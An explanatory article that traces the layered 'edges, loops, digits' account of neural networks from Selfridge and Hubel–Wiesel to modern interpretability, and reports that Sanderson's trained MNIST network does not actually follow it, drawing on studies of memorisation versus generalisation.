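# Edges, Loops, Digits: The Layered Feature-Detector Story and What Trained Neural Networks Learn

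## What is the edges-to-loops-to-digits story, and what network is it told about?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. It takes in numbers and outputs other numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains. Engineers use such functions when they cannot write down the rules of a task, and the standard teaching example is recognizing handwriting. Most people can recognize a scrawled 9 at once and even offer a rule for it, such as a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. But in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of his online textbook, Michael Nielsen points out that anyone who tries to make such rules precise soon gets lost in exceptions and special cases. Nobody has to state the rules for a neural network, because a training procedure sets the network's adjustable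 settings from examples.

Grant Sanderson, who makes animated mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, offered a picture of what a trained network does with an image in *But what is a neural network?*, published on 5 October 2017. In this layered story, one layer picks out small edges in the image, the next combines the edges into loops and lines, and the last combines the loops and lines into a digit. Sanderson told the story about one particular small network, which he described in exact numerical detail.

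### Neurons, weights and layers

Sanderson asks viewers to think of a neuron as a thing that holds a number, called its activation, which lies between 0 and 1 in his network. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron in the first layer holds the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the activations of the last layer are the network's answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and Nielsen notes that "hidden" only means "neither input nor output". In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

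Each connection has a weight, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. To work out a neuron's activation, one multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A bright input raises the neuron's activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias sets how large the weighted sum must be before the neuron becomes meaningfully active. If b is −10, the sum must exceed 10.

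The squeezing function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It gives 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.99995 when z is 10 and about 0.00005 when z is −10. The network needs a nonlinear function like this because if each layer only multiplied and added, the whole network would reduce to one linear function of the pixels, however many layers it had. But the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, so when the sum is very large or very negative, changing a weight hardly alters the activation and learning becomes very slow. Most later networks instead use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns every negative sum into 0 and leaves positive sums as they are.

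### The network of 13,002 numbers

The digit network takes 28-by-28-pixel images, so its input layer has 784 neurons. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and an output layer of 10 neurons, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest activation. Every neuron after the input layer also has a bias, and the parameter count is as follows.

| Connections | Weights | Biases |
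|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

The network has 13,002 adjustable numbers, and nearly 97 per cent of them belong to the first hidden layer, which is supposed to find edges.

In the written version of the lesson, Sanderson calls the hidden layers an arbitrary choice. He picked two layers because of how he wanted to motivate the structure, and 16 neurons because that number fitted nicely on the screen. The network has one hidden layer for edges and one for loops and lines because he already had the story in mind, so the match between the story's stages and the network's layers is no evidence that the story is true.

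Training sets the 13,002 numbers using MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit. Of these, 60,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. According to Nielsen, the training images came from 250 people, half of them US Census Bureau employees and half high school students, and the test images came from a different 250. A good test score therefore means the network can recognize digits written by people whose handwriting it wasn't trained on.

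Training begins with random weights and biases, so the network's first outputs are useless. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, the next lesson in the series, explains how to measure the error as a single number, the cost, which training can reduce. For an image of a 3, the desired output is 1 on the neuron for 3 and 0 on the other nine. The cost of that image is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. If the network gives 0.4 for 3, 0.8 for 8 and 0 for everything else, the cost is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A perfect answer has a cost of 0. The network's cost is the average over all the training images.

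Gradient descent lowers this average through repeated small changes. For each of the 13,002 numbers, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost, and how steeply. It then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the cost, further where the slope is steeper, and repeats. In practice it estimates the slopes from a small random batch of images, because using all of them at each step would take too long. The method depends on smoothness. Older artificial neurons, called perceptrons, jumped straight from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and Nielsen explains that a tiny change in one weight could flip such a neuron and disrupt everything after it. The sigmoid is a smoothed version of the same step.

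The procedure works well even on a plain network. Nielsen trained one with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, and after one pass through the training images it classified 9,129 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Its best result over 30 passes was 9,542. The cost depends only on the ten outputs and the labels. This matters for the layered story because it means no one specifies what a hidden neuron should respond to.

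### The story as Sanderson tells it

Nobody specifies what the hidden layers should do, so Sanderson asks why we should expect them to do anything sensible, and why the pixels should not connect directly to the outputs. He answers by describing how people recognise digits. A 9 has a loop at the top and a line on the right, an 8 has the same upper loop with another below it, and a 4 breaks into three lines. In a perfect world, he suggests, each neuron in the second hidden layer would correspond to one such component. One neuron, for example, would have an activation close to 1 whenever the image contained a loop near the top, as in a 9 or an 8. Any generally loopy pattern in that part of the image should do, not just one exact loop of pixels. The output layer would then only have to learn which components go with which digit.

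He admits that the network still has to recognise the loop, so he breaks the parts down further. A loop consists of several short edges, and a long line is either one long edge or a row of short ones. Perhaps, then, each neuron in the first hidden layer corresponds to one little edge in one particular place. An image of a 9 would activate the neurons for some 8 to 10 small edges, those would activate the neurons for "upper loop" and "long vertical line", and those two would activate the output neuron for 9. A single 9 would therefore use at least half of the first hidden layer, which has only 16 neurons.

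Sanderson presents all this as a hope, a word he repeats throughout the passage. He says that whether the trained network works this way is "another question", which he will return to after explaining training. Near the start of the video he also warns that the network will fall short of a couple of hopes one might have for it. He takes up the question in *Analyzing our neural network*, dated 16 October 2017, eleven days after the first video, on the series' contents page, 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*. His answer there is that the trained network does not follow the story. A viewer who watched only the first video would have seen the edges, the loops and the lit-up 9, with only those few spoken caveats.

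Sanderson says in the video that edge detection would also help with other kinds of image. He compares the layers to speech, where raw sound divides into distinct sounds, which combine into syllables, then words, then phrases. He finds layers appealing because they break one hard problem into steps that are each fairly easy.

### An edge neuron built by hand

Sanderson sets the weights of one neuron himself to show that the first of those steps is at least possible. He wants the neuron to respond to a short horizontal edge in one spot. By an edge he means a thin bright bar with dark above and below it. He first gives positive weights to the pixels where the bar should be and zero to all the others. The neuron then responds to the bar, but it responds just as strongly to a big bright blob covering the same pixels. So he gives negative weights to the pixels around the bar.

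The lesson does this with pictures, but an example with small numbers is easy to check. In this example, the neuron has the weights below on a 5 by 5 patch of pixels somewhere in the image. Its other 759 weights are 0, and its bias is −10, the value Sanderson uses as his example.

```
  0    0    0    0    0
 −2   −2   −2   −2   −2
 +4   +4   +4   +4   +4
 −2   −2   −2   −2   −2
  0    0    0    0    0
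```

If the middle row is bright and the rest dark, the weighted sum is 5 × 4 = 20. The bias lowers it to 10, and the sigmoid turns that into an activation of almost exactly 1. If the whole patch is bright, the middle row still adds 20, but the rows above and below it subtract 10 each, so the sum is 0. The bias lowers it to −10, and the activation is almost exactly 0. The next table shows these two cases and a few others, and compares the neuron with a version that has zeros in place of the −2s.

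| Bright pixels in the patch | Sum with negative weights | Activation | Sum without them | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Middle row (the bar) | 20 | about 1 | 20 | about 1 |
| All 25 (a blob) | 0 | about 0 | 20 | about 1 |
| Middle row and the row below it | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | about 1 |
| Only the row below the middle | −10 | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Middle column (a vertical stroke) | 0 | about 0 | 4 | about 0 |

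The negative weights make this neuron an edge detector. Without them, it would only measure the brightness of one row of pixels. They also make it sensitive to a stroke's thickness and position. A stroke two pixels thick lowers the activation to one half, and a bar one pixel too low produces no activation. To detect the same bar one row further down, the network would need another neuron, or one with a broader, blurrier pattern of weights.

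Sanderson draws such a neuron's 784 weights, one per pixel, as a 28 by 28 grid, or weight image. He colours positive weights blue and negative weights red, brighter where the weight is larger. The hand-set neuron's weight image would show a short blue bar between two fainter red ones on an empty background. After training, one can check the story directly by drawing the 16 weight images of the first hidden layer and seeing whether they look like that. This check works only for the first hidden layer, because a neuron in the second has 16 weights, each on a connection from another neuron, and these have no natural arrangement as a picture.

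The last step is just as easy to set by hand. If the second hidden layer did have neurons for an upper loop, a lower loop and a long vertical line, the output neuron for 9 could have weights of +10 from the upper loop, +10 from the line and −10 from the lower loop, with a bias of −15. A 9 then produces 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, which gives an activation of about 0.99. An 8, with its two loops, produces −15, and a 1, with only the line, produces −5, so both leave the neuron close to 0. The middle step is harder, because a neuron has to respond to any loopy shape near the top of the image using only 16 numbers from the layer before. Sanderson does not give weights for that neuron. He does suggest imagining setting all 13,002 weights and biases by hand, a thought experiment he calls both fun and horrifying, because a feeling for what the weights mean provides a starting point when a network fails or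 succeeds for unexpected reasons.

### Nielsen's four pieces of a zero

In his video's description, Sanderson recommends Nielsen's textbook and notes that it covers the same example. Nielsen's story about the hidden neurons differs in its details. His network has a single hidden layer, with 15 neurons in the diagram. He asks the reader to suppose that one hidden neuron detects a shape that forms part of a 0, and that three others detect the remaining parts. If all four are active, one can conclude that the image is a 0. Each neuron would detect its shape by weighting the pixels that overlap with it heavily and the rest only lightly.

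The neurons here detect quarters of a whole digit directly in the pixels, with no layer of edges in between. Nielsen doesn't mention negative weights at this point, so the problem with the blob returns, and a large smear of ink over the whole 0 would activate all four neurons. He does concede that a 0 could appear in other ways, such as shifted or slightly distorted. He uses these simple shapes only to give a plausible reason why a network with ten output neurons, one for each digit, might learn better than one with four that encode the answer in binary.

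He then takes most of this back, calling the whole account "just a heuristic" and saying that the network doesn't have to work the way he described, with hidden neurons that detect simple component shapes. He keeps it because it is a useful way to think when designing networks. It could be useful for that even if no trained network had a neuron that detects a quarter of a 0.

At the end of the chapter, Nielsen gives a longer version about faces. He divides the question of whether an image shows a face into whether it has an eye at the top left, a nose in the middle and a mouth below. The eye question then divides into questions about an eyebrow, eyelashes and an iris, and so on, until each question is simple enough for a single neuron connected to the pixels to answer. He again says that he does not intend this as a realistic design. But a few paragraphs later he uses the hierarchy as an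 explanation, not just an aid to intuition. He says that networks with many layers do so much better than networks with one because, "of course", they can build up a complex hierarchy of concepts.

### Features and directions

Sanderson's and Nielsen's stories share an easily missed assumption that each thing the network picks out has its own neuron. Testing this assumption requires a separate word for the thing picked out, and researchers who study the insides of networks call it a "feature". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle or a loop near the top. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out a programme for reading networks neuron by neuron, defines a feature more formally as a scalar function of the input, meaning a rule that gives one number for each image.

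Olah and colleagues use "direction" to mean a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, which is calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by its own fixed number and adding up the results. A single neuron is the special case in which one of the fixed numbers is 1 and all the others are 0, but a layer has far more directions than neurons.

Suppose the activation of neuron A is 0.4 when an image has only an upper loop, 0.4 when it has only a long line, 0.8 when it has both and 0 when it has neither. Neuron B is at 0.4 whenever there is a long line and at 0 otherwise. Neither neuron detects loops on its own, because A responds equally to a loop and a line, and B responds only to lines. But A minus B is 0.4 when the image has an upper loop and 0 when it doesn't, so the layer does represent the loop. A later neuron with a positive weight from A and an equal negative weight from B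 could use it, but someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would not find it.

Researchers use the word "feature" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features: individual neurons, directions, the items in a learned list of directions, and the nodes of a circuit, meaning a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave the exact mathematical form open but are stricter in requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of the thing in question and be causally relevant to it. By that standard, someone who observed that A minus B is high for images with loops would also have to change the activations of A and B along that direction and see whether the output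 for 9 changed.

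## Where did the story come from, and why did people believe it?

Versions of the layered story appeared in computing and in physiology around 1959, almost sixty years before Sanderson's video. For the next half-century it served mainly as a plan for building recognition machines and as a guess about the brain. Researchers could not show pictures that seemed to confirm it inside large trained networks until about 2012.

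### Selfridge's demons

In *Pandemonium* (1959), the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge described a machine for recognising patterns such as letters, made of parts he called demons, arranged in four levels. Data demons at the bottom store the input and pass it on. Computational demons, or subdemons, each perform a calculation on the data. Cognitive demons, one for each letter, weigh the results and "shriek" more or less loudly, and a single decision demon picks the loudest shriek. The digit network chooses its answer the same way.

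In a simpler version of the machine, each cognitive demon did all its own calculation. Parts of those calculations were the same, so Selfridge moved them down to the subdemons, where every cognitive demon could use the results. Sanderson's loop neuron, which helps recognize both 9s and 8s, is based on the same reasoning. Sharing saves work, but that is no reason to expect the shared results to be edges or loops. Selfridge described the subdemons' work only as "more or less complicated computations". He thought nobody could know the ideal construction in advance, so he wanted a machine that could improve itself.

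The demons became more specific as others retold the story. According to Mind Hacks' *Pandemonium's friendly demons* (2021), the model is best known through Leanne Hinton's drawings for a 1977 introductory psychology textbook. In the interactive version that accompanies Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, the subdemons have become "feature demons", and the reader can click on a letter's demon to see which feature demons it responds to. The text with it adds that Pandemonium turned out to mimic the structure of the primate brain in some important ways. Selfridge had proposed a design, without evidence about what a trained system would learn.

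### Slits of light in the cat's visual cortex

The link to the brain came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded the firing of single nerve cells in cats. Their 1959 paper described how cells in the visual cortex responded to small spots of light. For *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they projected patterns of light onto a screen 1.5 metres from each of forty anaesthetised cats while advancing a fine tungsten electrode through the cat's cortex.

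They classified 233 of their 303 cells as "simple". In a typical simple cell, light on a narrow strip of the visual field raised the firing rate, and light on either side of the strip lowered it. The best stationary stimulus was a slit of light that just covered the strip, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or eliminated it. Light over the whole area had little or no effect because the effects of the two kinds of region cancelled out. The hand-set edge neuron, with its row of +4s between rows of −2s, behaves in much the same way.

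The other 70 cells were "complex", and a map made with small spots could not predict their responses. One did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain both types. A simple cell would receive signals from cells with small round fields lined up in a row. A complex cell would receive signals from simple cells that all responded best to the same angle but at slightly different positions, so a line at that angle would excite at least one of them wherever it fell.

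The recordings were solid evidence that the cells existed, but Hubel and Wiesel inferred the wiring. They thought the available techniques hopelessly inadequate for finding all the inputs to a cortical cell and examining them one by one. They called their diagrams "obviously tentative" and asked readers not to take them literally, although they thought it likely that complex fields were built from simpler ones.

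Hubel and Wiesel's scheme also differs from the layered story in its second step. A complex cell detects the same thing as the simple cells that feed it, a line at a given angle, but over a wider area. They remarked that a complex cell is in a sense less selective than those simple cells. Nothing in the scheme corresponds to a loop. The closest they came was to speculate that, assuming such cells exist, complex cells might feed a cell "of still higher order" that responds to a whole form wherever it appears.

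Later writers gave the findings great authority. In a note for *The Journal of Physiology* on the 1959 paper's fiftieth anniversary, Brian Robertson (2009) credits the paper with revolutionizing the understanding of visual processing and leading to Hubel and Wiesel's 1981 Nobel Prize.

### Networks built to the plan

Kunihiko Fukushima turned the wiring scheme into a computer program, the Neocognitron, which he published in 1980. It alternates layers of "S-cells", named after simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", named after complex ones. An S-cell responds to a particular pattern in a small patch of the layer below. A C-cell responds when any of several neighbouring S-cells for the same pattern does, so a small shift in the image has little effect on it. Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers and trained the network, without labels, to tell a handful of numerals apart. Training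 determined which patterns the S-cells responded to, but Fukushima had fixed the small patches and the alternating layers beforehand.

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the small patches and trained the network on labelled examples by gradient descent. Their 1989 network read handwritten digits from postcodes on American mail. It learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels and misread about 5 per cent of 2,007 others. They confined each hidden neuron to a small patch because earlier work on pattern recognition had shown that it helps to extract local features and combine them into larger ones. In a 1998 paper they introduced a network called LeNet-5 and reported an error rate below 1 per cent on MNIST. They wrote that neurons confined to small patches can extract elementary features such as oriented edges, end-points and corners, which later layers combine.

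These networks worked, but their success is weak evidence for the layered story because their designers built part of it into the architecture. Each first-layer neuron in LeNet-5 takes input from only 25 pixels, too few to contain a loop of ordinary size, so it can detect only small features, and only later layers can respond to anything larger. A good test score doesn't show that those small features are edges. LeCun also played down the connection with the brain. In a later chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen quotes him calling the biological inspiration "very tenuous", which was why LeCun preferred the word "units" to "neurons".

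### Pictures from inside trained networks

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in a competition to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4 per cent, against 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. After this result, many researchers wanted to know what such networks had learned.

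The AlexNet paper included a picture of the 96 filters in the network's first layer. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in red, green and blue, so one can print its weights directly as a small colour image, much as Sanderson draws a weight image. Nobody had programmed the network to look for stripes, but many of the filters were striped patches at various angles, which resemble the receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Others were blobs of colour.

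As with the digit network's weight images, this works only for the first layer. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues warn in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) that the nonlinear functions between layers can make pictures of later weights misleading. AlexNet's filters therefore supported the edge step of the story but had no bearing on parts or objects. Edge-like filters also don't require a deep network. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained them from unlabelled natural images with sparse coding, a single-layer method.

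Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to make pictures for the later layers. They trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, which took about 12 days on one graphics processor. They then ran photographs through it and traced individual activations back to the pixels:

1. Choose one activation in a layer and set all the others in that layer to zero.
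2. Undo the pooling, the step in which the network keeps only the largest activation in each small region. The network has recorded where each largest value came from, so the value goes back to that place.
3. Set negative values to zero, as the ReLU does.
4. Apply the layer's own filters in reverse, which gives a pattern in the layer below.
5. Repeat until the pattern reaches the pixels.

The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most stand out. Zeiler and Fergus did this for a random selection of filters in layers 2 to 5. For each filter, they showed the nine strongest activations across a separate set of photographs, next to the patches that caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 responded to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs,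 and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses.

No earlier evidence had matched the layered story so closely, and Zeiler and Fergus supported it with tests. They slid a grey square over a photograph and found that a layer-5 filter's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the filter's picture. They also masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently layer 5 changed. The two eyes scored 0.067 and 0.069 (lower is more consistent), compared with 0.107 for random regions. The result for the nose is less clear, at 0.079 with a margin of error of 0.017.

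Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square test also showed that the network doesn't always rely on the part of an image that its strongest filter responds to. In one photograph the strongest layer-5 filter responded to the text on a car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. In another the strongest filter responded to people's faces, but the answer depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explained this by saying that the classifier uses many filters at once. The nine-picture display can also hide a filter's weaker responses. A filter that responds strongly to dog faces and more weakly to something unrelated would look as specialized as one that responds only to dog faces.

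*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey of the field, raises further doubts about such pictures. It reports that the method tends to emphasise edges already present in the input image, and that the main alternative, which searches for the input that most excites a given neuron, does not necessarily show edges in the lower layers. It also describes the subjective reading of such pictures, usually by the researchers who made them, as a major limitation of the whole approach.

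### The cat neuron

The popular image of a neuron that stands for a whole object came from a different kind of network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which images contained them. They cited a neuroscience conjecture that the brain has "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one specific person or type of object. Their network was a nine-layer autoencoder, which learns by trying to reproduce its own input. It had a billion adjustable weights, and each neuron took input from only a small region of the layer below. It trained for three days on 1,000 machines, using one 200 by 200 pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

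They then tested every neuron on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces, and looked for the one whose activation best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron was right 81.7 per cent of the time. Always answering "not a face" would score 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74 per cent. When Le and colleagues removed images with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5 per cent, which is good evidence that the network had learned something about faces from seeing them. The 48 test images that activated the neuron most showed faces, as did an artificial image they computed to activate it as much as possible.

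They ran the same search for cat faces and human bodies. The best cat neuron, which newspapers made famous in 2012, scored about 75 per cent on a test with the same proportion of other images as the face test. Being the best neuron for cats is a much weaker property than being a cat detector in Sanderson's sense, which would be near 1 for cats and near 0 for everything else. Even the face neuron was wrong on nearly 6,800 of the 37,000 images. The search also started from whole concepts such as faces, so it could not show whether the layers below had found edges and then parts of faces.

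### The standard description

LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton combined these ideas in *Deep learning*, a 2015 review in *Nature*. They wrote that, for an image, the first layer typically detects edges at particular angles and places. The second typically detects motifs, or arrangements of edges, and a third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, which later layers combine into objects. They wrote that simple and complex cells directly inspired the layers of convolutional networks. "Typically" and "may" make the description of layers a claim about common tendencies, but readers could easily take it as an account of what layers are for. The review also discussed the rival idea of distributed representation, in which a network represents a thing as a pattern of activity across many neurons.

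The textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville (2016) gave the story its best-known diagram. In the introductory chapter, rows of circles joined by arrows lead from pixels to edges, then to corners and contours, then to object parts, and finally to an answer such as "car" or "person". The pictures beside the rows come from Zeiler and Fergus, but the circles and arrows are the usual drawing of a generic layered network, and the surrounding text presents the fully connected network as the model example of deep learning. A reader could easily conclude that the pictures show what any such network learns. In a later chapter, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write more cautiously that a very wide variety of learning methods produce edge detectors when applied to natural images, so finding edge detectors is poor evidence that any one method works like the brain.

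Later surveys repeated the description. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) applies the same tracing method to CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and reports edges and corners in the lower layers and "similar textures such as mesh patterns" in the third. The wording for the third layer is almost exactly Zeiler and Fergus's.

### What the evidence left out

The physiological findings came from cats, and the famous pictures came from networks trained on photographs or video frames. But Sanderson told the story about a small fully connected network trained on digits. The table compares the first layers, which should detect edges if the story is right.

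| Network | Training images | What one first-layer neuron sees | First-layer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Over a million labelled photographs | 11 × 11 pixels, in colour | 96, repeated across the image |
| Zeiler and Fergus | 1.3 million labelled photographs | 7 × 7 pixels, in colour | 96, repeated across the image |
| Le and colleagues | 10 million unlabelled video frames | 18 × 18 pixels, in colour | Separate ones at each position |
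| Nielsen's convolutional network | MNIST digits | 5 × 5 pixels | 20, repeated across the image |
| The digit network | MNIST digits | All 784 pixels | 16, each used once |

Even after pooling, the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network passes on a 55 by 55 grid of activations for each of its 96 filters, or 290,400 numbers per photograph, while the digit network's first hidden layer passes on 16. The digit network's first-layer neurons also aren't restricted to a small window of the image, so nothing in the design pushes them to detect a short edge in one place.

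Nielsen's network is a useful intermediate case because it shares AlexNet's small windows but learned from different data. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* shows the 20 first-layer filters that it learned from MNIST. Many have distinct light and dark regions, more than one would expect by chance, but Nielsen finds it difficult to tell what they detect. He is certain that they are not Gabor filters, the striped edge detectors used in older image-recognition methods. This is one person's inspection of one network, and a grid of 25 weights leaves little room for stripes to show. But it suggests that small windows, which the story's digit network lacks, are not enough on their own to produce the tidy edge detectors in the famous pictures.

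## What did the trained digit network turn out to do?

After explaining training, Sanderson returns to his question about the hidden layers, late in the second video and in a separate written lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*. The trained network classified about 96 per cent of new images correctly. Sanderson says that changes to the hidden layers and a few other tweaks can raise this to about 98 per cent, and that more sophisticated networks reach 99.75. He shows some of the images his network got wrong and thinks the mistakes are somewhat excusable, because the digits are hard to read.

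He then drew the weight images of the first hidden layer. They looked "almost random", with some loose patterns and what he calls strange blobby shapes, rather than short bars on an empty background. He answers "not at all" to the question of whether this network had learned to find edges and then parts of digits.

Sanderson also gave the network an image of random pixels, and it labelled the noise a 5 as confidently as it would label a real 5. Each output neuron has its own sigmoid, so all ten outputs could have stayed near 0 to indicate that the image contained no digit. But every training image contained a digit, so the desired output always had a 1 somewhere. Sanderson says the cost function gave the network no incentive to be anything but utterly confident, which isn't quite right for ambiguous handwriting. If a certain scrawl is a 4 half the time and a 9 half the time, an output of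 0.5 on both neurons gives an average cost of 0.5. A confident 4 has a cost of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1. So training favours hedging between two digits in such cases, but it gives the network no incentive to reject an image altogether.

The noise test has little bearing on the layered story, because training on the same images would not have taught even a network with perfect edge and loop neurons to reject noise. The evidence against the story in this network comes from the weight images.

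### How much the weight images settle

A neuron in the first hidden layer has only 784 weights and a bias, so an image of its weights leaves out just one number. An edge detector would also be easy to recognise in such an image. Looking at 16 of these images is therefore a better test of whether the first layer detects edges than it sounds. It is still one person's judgement of one small network after one training run, and a different random start would have produced different weights.

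The weight images show almost nothing about the second hidden layer, where, according to the layered story, loops and lines are detected. A neuron there could in principle respond to upper loops even though it gets its information from blobs instead of edges. Its own 16 weights don't form a picture. Adding up the 16 weight images, each multiplied by the neuron's weight for it, doesn't give an accurate one either, because the first layer applies a sigmoid after multiplying and adding. Extra ink that raises a first-layer neuron's sum from −5 to 5 raises its activation by 0.99, but raising the sum from 10 to 20 adds only 0.00005. The same pixels can therefore matter much more in one image than in another, which a fixed picture can't show.

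Finding out what a second-layer neuron does requires feeding images to the network and recording when the neuron becomes active. Readers can do this one drawing at a time with the lesson's drawing tool, which updates every neuron as they draw. Sanderson does not report a systematic test of the second layer.

### Did the network just memorise its examples?

The weights look almost random, so the network may have stored its training images without finding anything the digits have in common. The video ends with an interview with Lisha Li, and its description on 3Blue1Brown lists three papers she refers to. Two are about memorisation and the third is about the parameter settings that training ends at. None is a study of what hidden neurons detect.

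Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, randomly relabelled the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An image now gave no clue to its label, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. One fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons matched 99.34 per cent of the random labels, then scored 10.61 per cent on the test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same design fitted the training set perfectly and scored 50.51 per cent on the test. Convolutional networks also fitted the random labels, and one matched 95.20 per cent of more than a million random labels on ImageNet, drawn from 1,000 categories.

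A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that a network has found any pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tested the standard explanation for why large networks don't simply memorise, which is that regularisation techniques, such as penalising large weights, prevent it. Networks did well on real data without any regularisation, and some still fitted random labels with it.

Sanderson's digit network is much less likely to have memorised its training data than the networks in these experiments. The fully connected network above had 24 parameters for every training image, while the digit network has about one for every 4.6 images. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n images of d pixels. For MNIST that is 2 × 60,000 + 784 = 120,784 weights, more than nine times as many parameters as the digit network has. The theorem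 doesn't rule out a smaller network fitting the labels. But 60,000 random choices among ten digits contain about 199,000 bits, so the digit network would have to store an average of more than 15 bits per weight and bias. It also scored 96 per cent on images it had not seen in training, which a stored list of labels could not achieve.

The paper's most useful result for the layered story comes from a model with no hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a kernel method, which compares a new image with every training image and adds up the similarities, weighted by coefficients chosen to reproduce all the training labels. It misclassified only 1.2 per cent of the test images, fewer than Sanderson's network, although nothing in it represented an edge or a loop. The error fell to 0.6 per cent when they first passed the images through Gabor filters, which detect edges, so edges evidently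 help with reading digits. But the model recognised nearly 99 per cent of new digits without detecting any parts, so a good MNIST score is not evidence that a network has found parts.

### Patterns before memorisation

A network that can memorise may not do so when the labels are real. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a fully connected network for a single pass through the data, starting from 100 different random settings. With real data, the network classified some images correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When they replaced the images with noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. If the network stored examples one by one, all of them should be about equally hard to learn, so the easy images suggest that it was using something many images share.

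Another of their tests used a network very close to Sanderson's, with two layers of 16 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They measured how strongly each training image influenced the network's loss (its cost) over the course of training. A small share of the real digits had a large influence, compared with nearly all of the random examples. This makes sense if the network memorises noise but not digits, because many other 7s contain the same information as an ordinary 7, while no other example contains the information in a random one.

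They also gave 20 to 80 per cent of the training data false labels. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted the whole training set, then fell as the network fitted the false labels. So the network learned the general patterns first and memorised afterwards.

The two papers' results on training time are compatible, though they seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor, but they did not vary the number of examples. Arpit and colleagues found that training on noise took longer and that the gap widened substantially as they added examples.

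These experiments give good reason to think that a small digit classifier learns shared patterns. They don't show that the patterns are edges or loops, because "pattern" here covers any regularity common to many images, including a blob of ink in roughly the same place. Arpit and colleagues say it is still unclear why networks find solutions that generalise. They believe hierarchical representations probably play an important part, but did not test this. Their results also give a reason to be wary of neat pictures of weights. When they trained a convolutional network on real photographs with random labels, its first-layer filters still suggested that it was using patterns shared between the photographs, so orderly filters can appear in a network that has learned nothing useful about its labels.

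Later work has mostly supported the distinction between learning and memorising. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared what different networks had learned and memorised, and concluded that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". According to *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, the later layers of networks that generalise resemble one another more than the later layers of networks that memorise. The survey also describes disagreement over where networks store memorised examples. Several studies pointed to the last few layers, but more recent work found that layers throughout the network contribute.

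Researchers still treat the random-label result as a puzzle. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses it alongside experiments from 2015 in which, contrary to what classical theory suggests, test error on MNIST and CIFAR10 kept falling as networks grew beyond the size they needed to fit every training example.

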